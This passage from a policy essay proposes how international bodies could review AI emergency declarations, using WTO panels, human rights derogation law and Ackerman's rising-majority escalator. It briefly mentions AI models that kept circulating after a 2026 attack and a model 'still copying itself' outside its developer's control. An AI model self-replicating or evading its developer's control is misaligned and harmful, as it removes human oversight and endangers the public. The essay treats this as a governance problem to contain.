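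Only governments can bring WTO cases. Under the same rule, a company harmed by an AI declaration would need its home government to ask for a review. States could instead let companies apply directly, while keeping the declaration in force until the panel ruled.

### Conditions on each measure

Human rights law contains another open-ended emergency standard. Article 4 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a UN treaty from 1966, lets a state suspend some of its obligations during a "public emergency which threatens the life of the nation". The state must meet several further conditions:

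- It must officially proclaim the emergency.
- Its measures may go only as far as the situation strictly requires.
- They must be consistent with its other obligations under international law and must not discriminate solely on grounds such as race, sex or religion.
- It must immediately tell the other parties which provisions it has suspended and why, and tell them again when the suspension ends.

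Some rights, including the right not to be tortured, remain in force in any emergency.

The UN Human Rights Committee, which monitors the Covenant, has rejected emergency claims that came without evidence. Uruguay's military government had banned some opponents from politics for up to 15 years, and cited an emergency when they complained. In 1981 the committee replied that a government could not escape its obligations just by invoking exceptional circumstances. The government had to describe the facts in enough detail to justify its claim, and Uruguay had not done so. However, the committee's findings are not binding court judgments.

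Judges often find it easier to review a measure than the emergency behind it. In 2004, Britain's highest court applied similar wording in the European Convention on Human Rights to the detention without trial of foreign terrorism suspects. Eight of the nine judges would not overrule the government's view that there was an emergency. The court still found the detention unlawful, partly because the government had not needed to detain British suspects who posed a similar threat.

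States could copy this structure for AI. Reviewers would give the official some leeway on whether there was an emergency, then examine each restriction on a model much more strictly. States could also name measures that no emergency would justify, such as forcing a developer to hand its model weights to another government. States might agree more easily on a closed list of forbidden measures than on a closed list of emergencies, and the list of forbidden measures would address China's concern about outsiders getting access to weights.

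### Making renewal harder each time

In *The Emergency Constitution* (2004), the American legal scholar Bruce Ackerman proposed a way to stop governments' temporary powers after terrorist attacks from becoming permanent. The executive could act alone only until the legislature had time to meet. A simple majority of legislators could then approve the emergency for two or three months. Each renewal would last two months and require a majority of 60% the first time, 70% the second and 80% after that.

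The escalator requires larger majorities to extend an emergency as time passes. Legislators may approve almost anything just after an attack, but a small group of doubters could eventually end the emergency. American law does nearly the opposite by letting the president renew an emergency alone. South Africa's constitution has a milder escalator, under which parliament can first extend a state of emergency by a simple majority but needs 60% for later extensions.

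In an AI agreement with 100 member states, an official could declare an emergency for two weeks, after which 51 states would have to vote to continue it. Later renewals would need 60, 70 and then 80 votes, so 21 states could eventually end the emergency by withholding their votes. Two months between the early votes would be too long, because a company might fix or replace the AI model involved within weeks.

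Rising majorities could end an emergency too soon. If a stolen model were still circulating after six months, 21 governments could vote the emergency down because they were tired of it or because a powerful ally had asked them to. Ackerman's system also does not address the case of an official who never declares an emergency. It is best suited to coercive measures, where the main danger is that governments will keep using them for too long. A duty to share information could continue under a simple majority.

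### Secret, one-sided and outdated evidence

These reviews would work only if the reviewers could see the evidence. After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI held most of the important records and could redact METR's report. A review panel would need the original records, even if it published only a summary.

The WTO panel faced a smaller version of this problem. It adopted special procedures to protect confidential business information. But when Russia complained that the European Union had published its own submissions in the case, the panel found no breach and rejected the idea that legal arguments are inherently confidential. An AI panel could similarly let a developer keep an unpatched software flaw secret, but not its argument that the incident fell outside the criteria.

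A developer might also refuse to hand over its records, or delete them. States could require it to preserve logs and a copy of the model as soon as an official opened an assessment, with an independent body holding a sealed duplicate. If the developer still withheld evidence, reviewers could presume that it would have supported the declaration. Courts sometimes draw similar inferences, and the presumption would discourage developers from withholding evidence.

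Outdated evidence is harder to deal with, because a justified declaration can become unnecessary within days. Reviewers should therefore decide separately whether the official was justified at the time and whether the emergency still exists. Suppose an official had declared an emergency on 17 July 2026, before anyone knew who had attacked Hugging Face. The emergency might have seemed over by 23 July, when OpenAI reported shutting down the models involved, but the company found another copy six days later. An emergency should end once someone independent of the developer has confirmed that the danger is over.

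### A broad test for sharing, a narrow test for stopping

States could make an open-ended standard much safer by separating the declaration from the measures that follow it. The declaration would oblige governments and companies to share information, but any order to restrict a model would need a separate finding under a stricter standard. The time limits in this table are illustrative.

| Step | Test | Decision-maker | Time limit |
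|---|---|---|---|
| Share information and convene governments | AI is a plausible cause, and the event may need a coordinated response | One official | Two weeks, then a majority vote |
| Recommend voluntary precautions | The precaution would probably do more good than harm, even if AI is not the cause | The same official, with expert advice | One month |
| Restrict or halt a particular model | Evidence links the model to severe harm across borders that is continuing or imminent, and no milder measure would stop it | A vote of governments | One week, then rising majorities |

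On 17 July, the attack on Hugging Face would have met the first test but not the last, because nobody knew which model was responsible. The official could have required every major developer to check whether its own agents were involved, without making any company stop its work based on a guess. OpenAI might then have found the answer sooner.

If an international body could not halt a model itself, the governments with authority over the developer or its servers would have to carry out the body's vote to halt it. An agreement could require them to comply, or it could let them refuse if they publicly explained why within a day. The United States would probably accept only the second version, if it accepted either.

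Because some failures may spread too fast for two separate decisions, the official could make the first finding and request the vote within the same hour. For the fastest cases, states could let the official alone order a provisional 24-hour halt if the event matched an entry on a short list, such as a developer's confirmed loss of control over a model that is still copying itself. The list would restrict the most dangerous power without limiting who could receive a warning.

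A more serious objection is that people may ignore the separation, just as governments have often closed their borders against WHO's advice. If an AI declaration named a model, hospitals and banks might drop it the same day, regardless of the treaty's terms. The official could reduce this risk by leaving the company's name out of the public declaration until there was evidence against a particular model, and by stating which services were still safe to use.

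A mistaken order to halt a model could still cost a company money. Ackerman proposed compensating innocent people the government detained during an emergency, and states could likewise compensate a developer if reviewers found that the order had no reasonable basis when it was issued. If the governments that voted for the order had to pay, they would have a reason to examine the evidence before trying to shut down a rival's model. But poorer countries might then be afraid to vote for a justified halt, so it would be fairer to cover honest mistakes from a common fund and charge individual governments only when they knowingly relied on false evidence.
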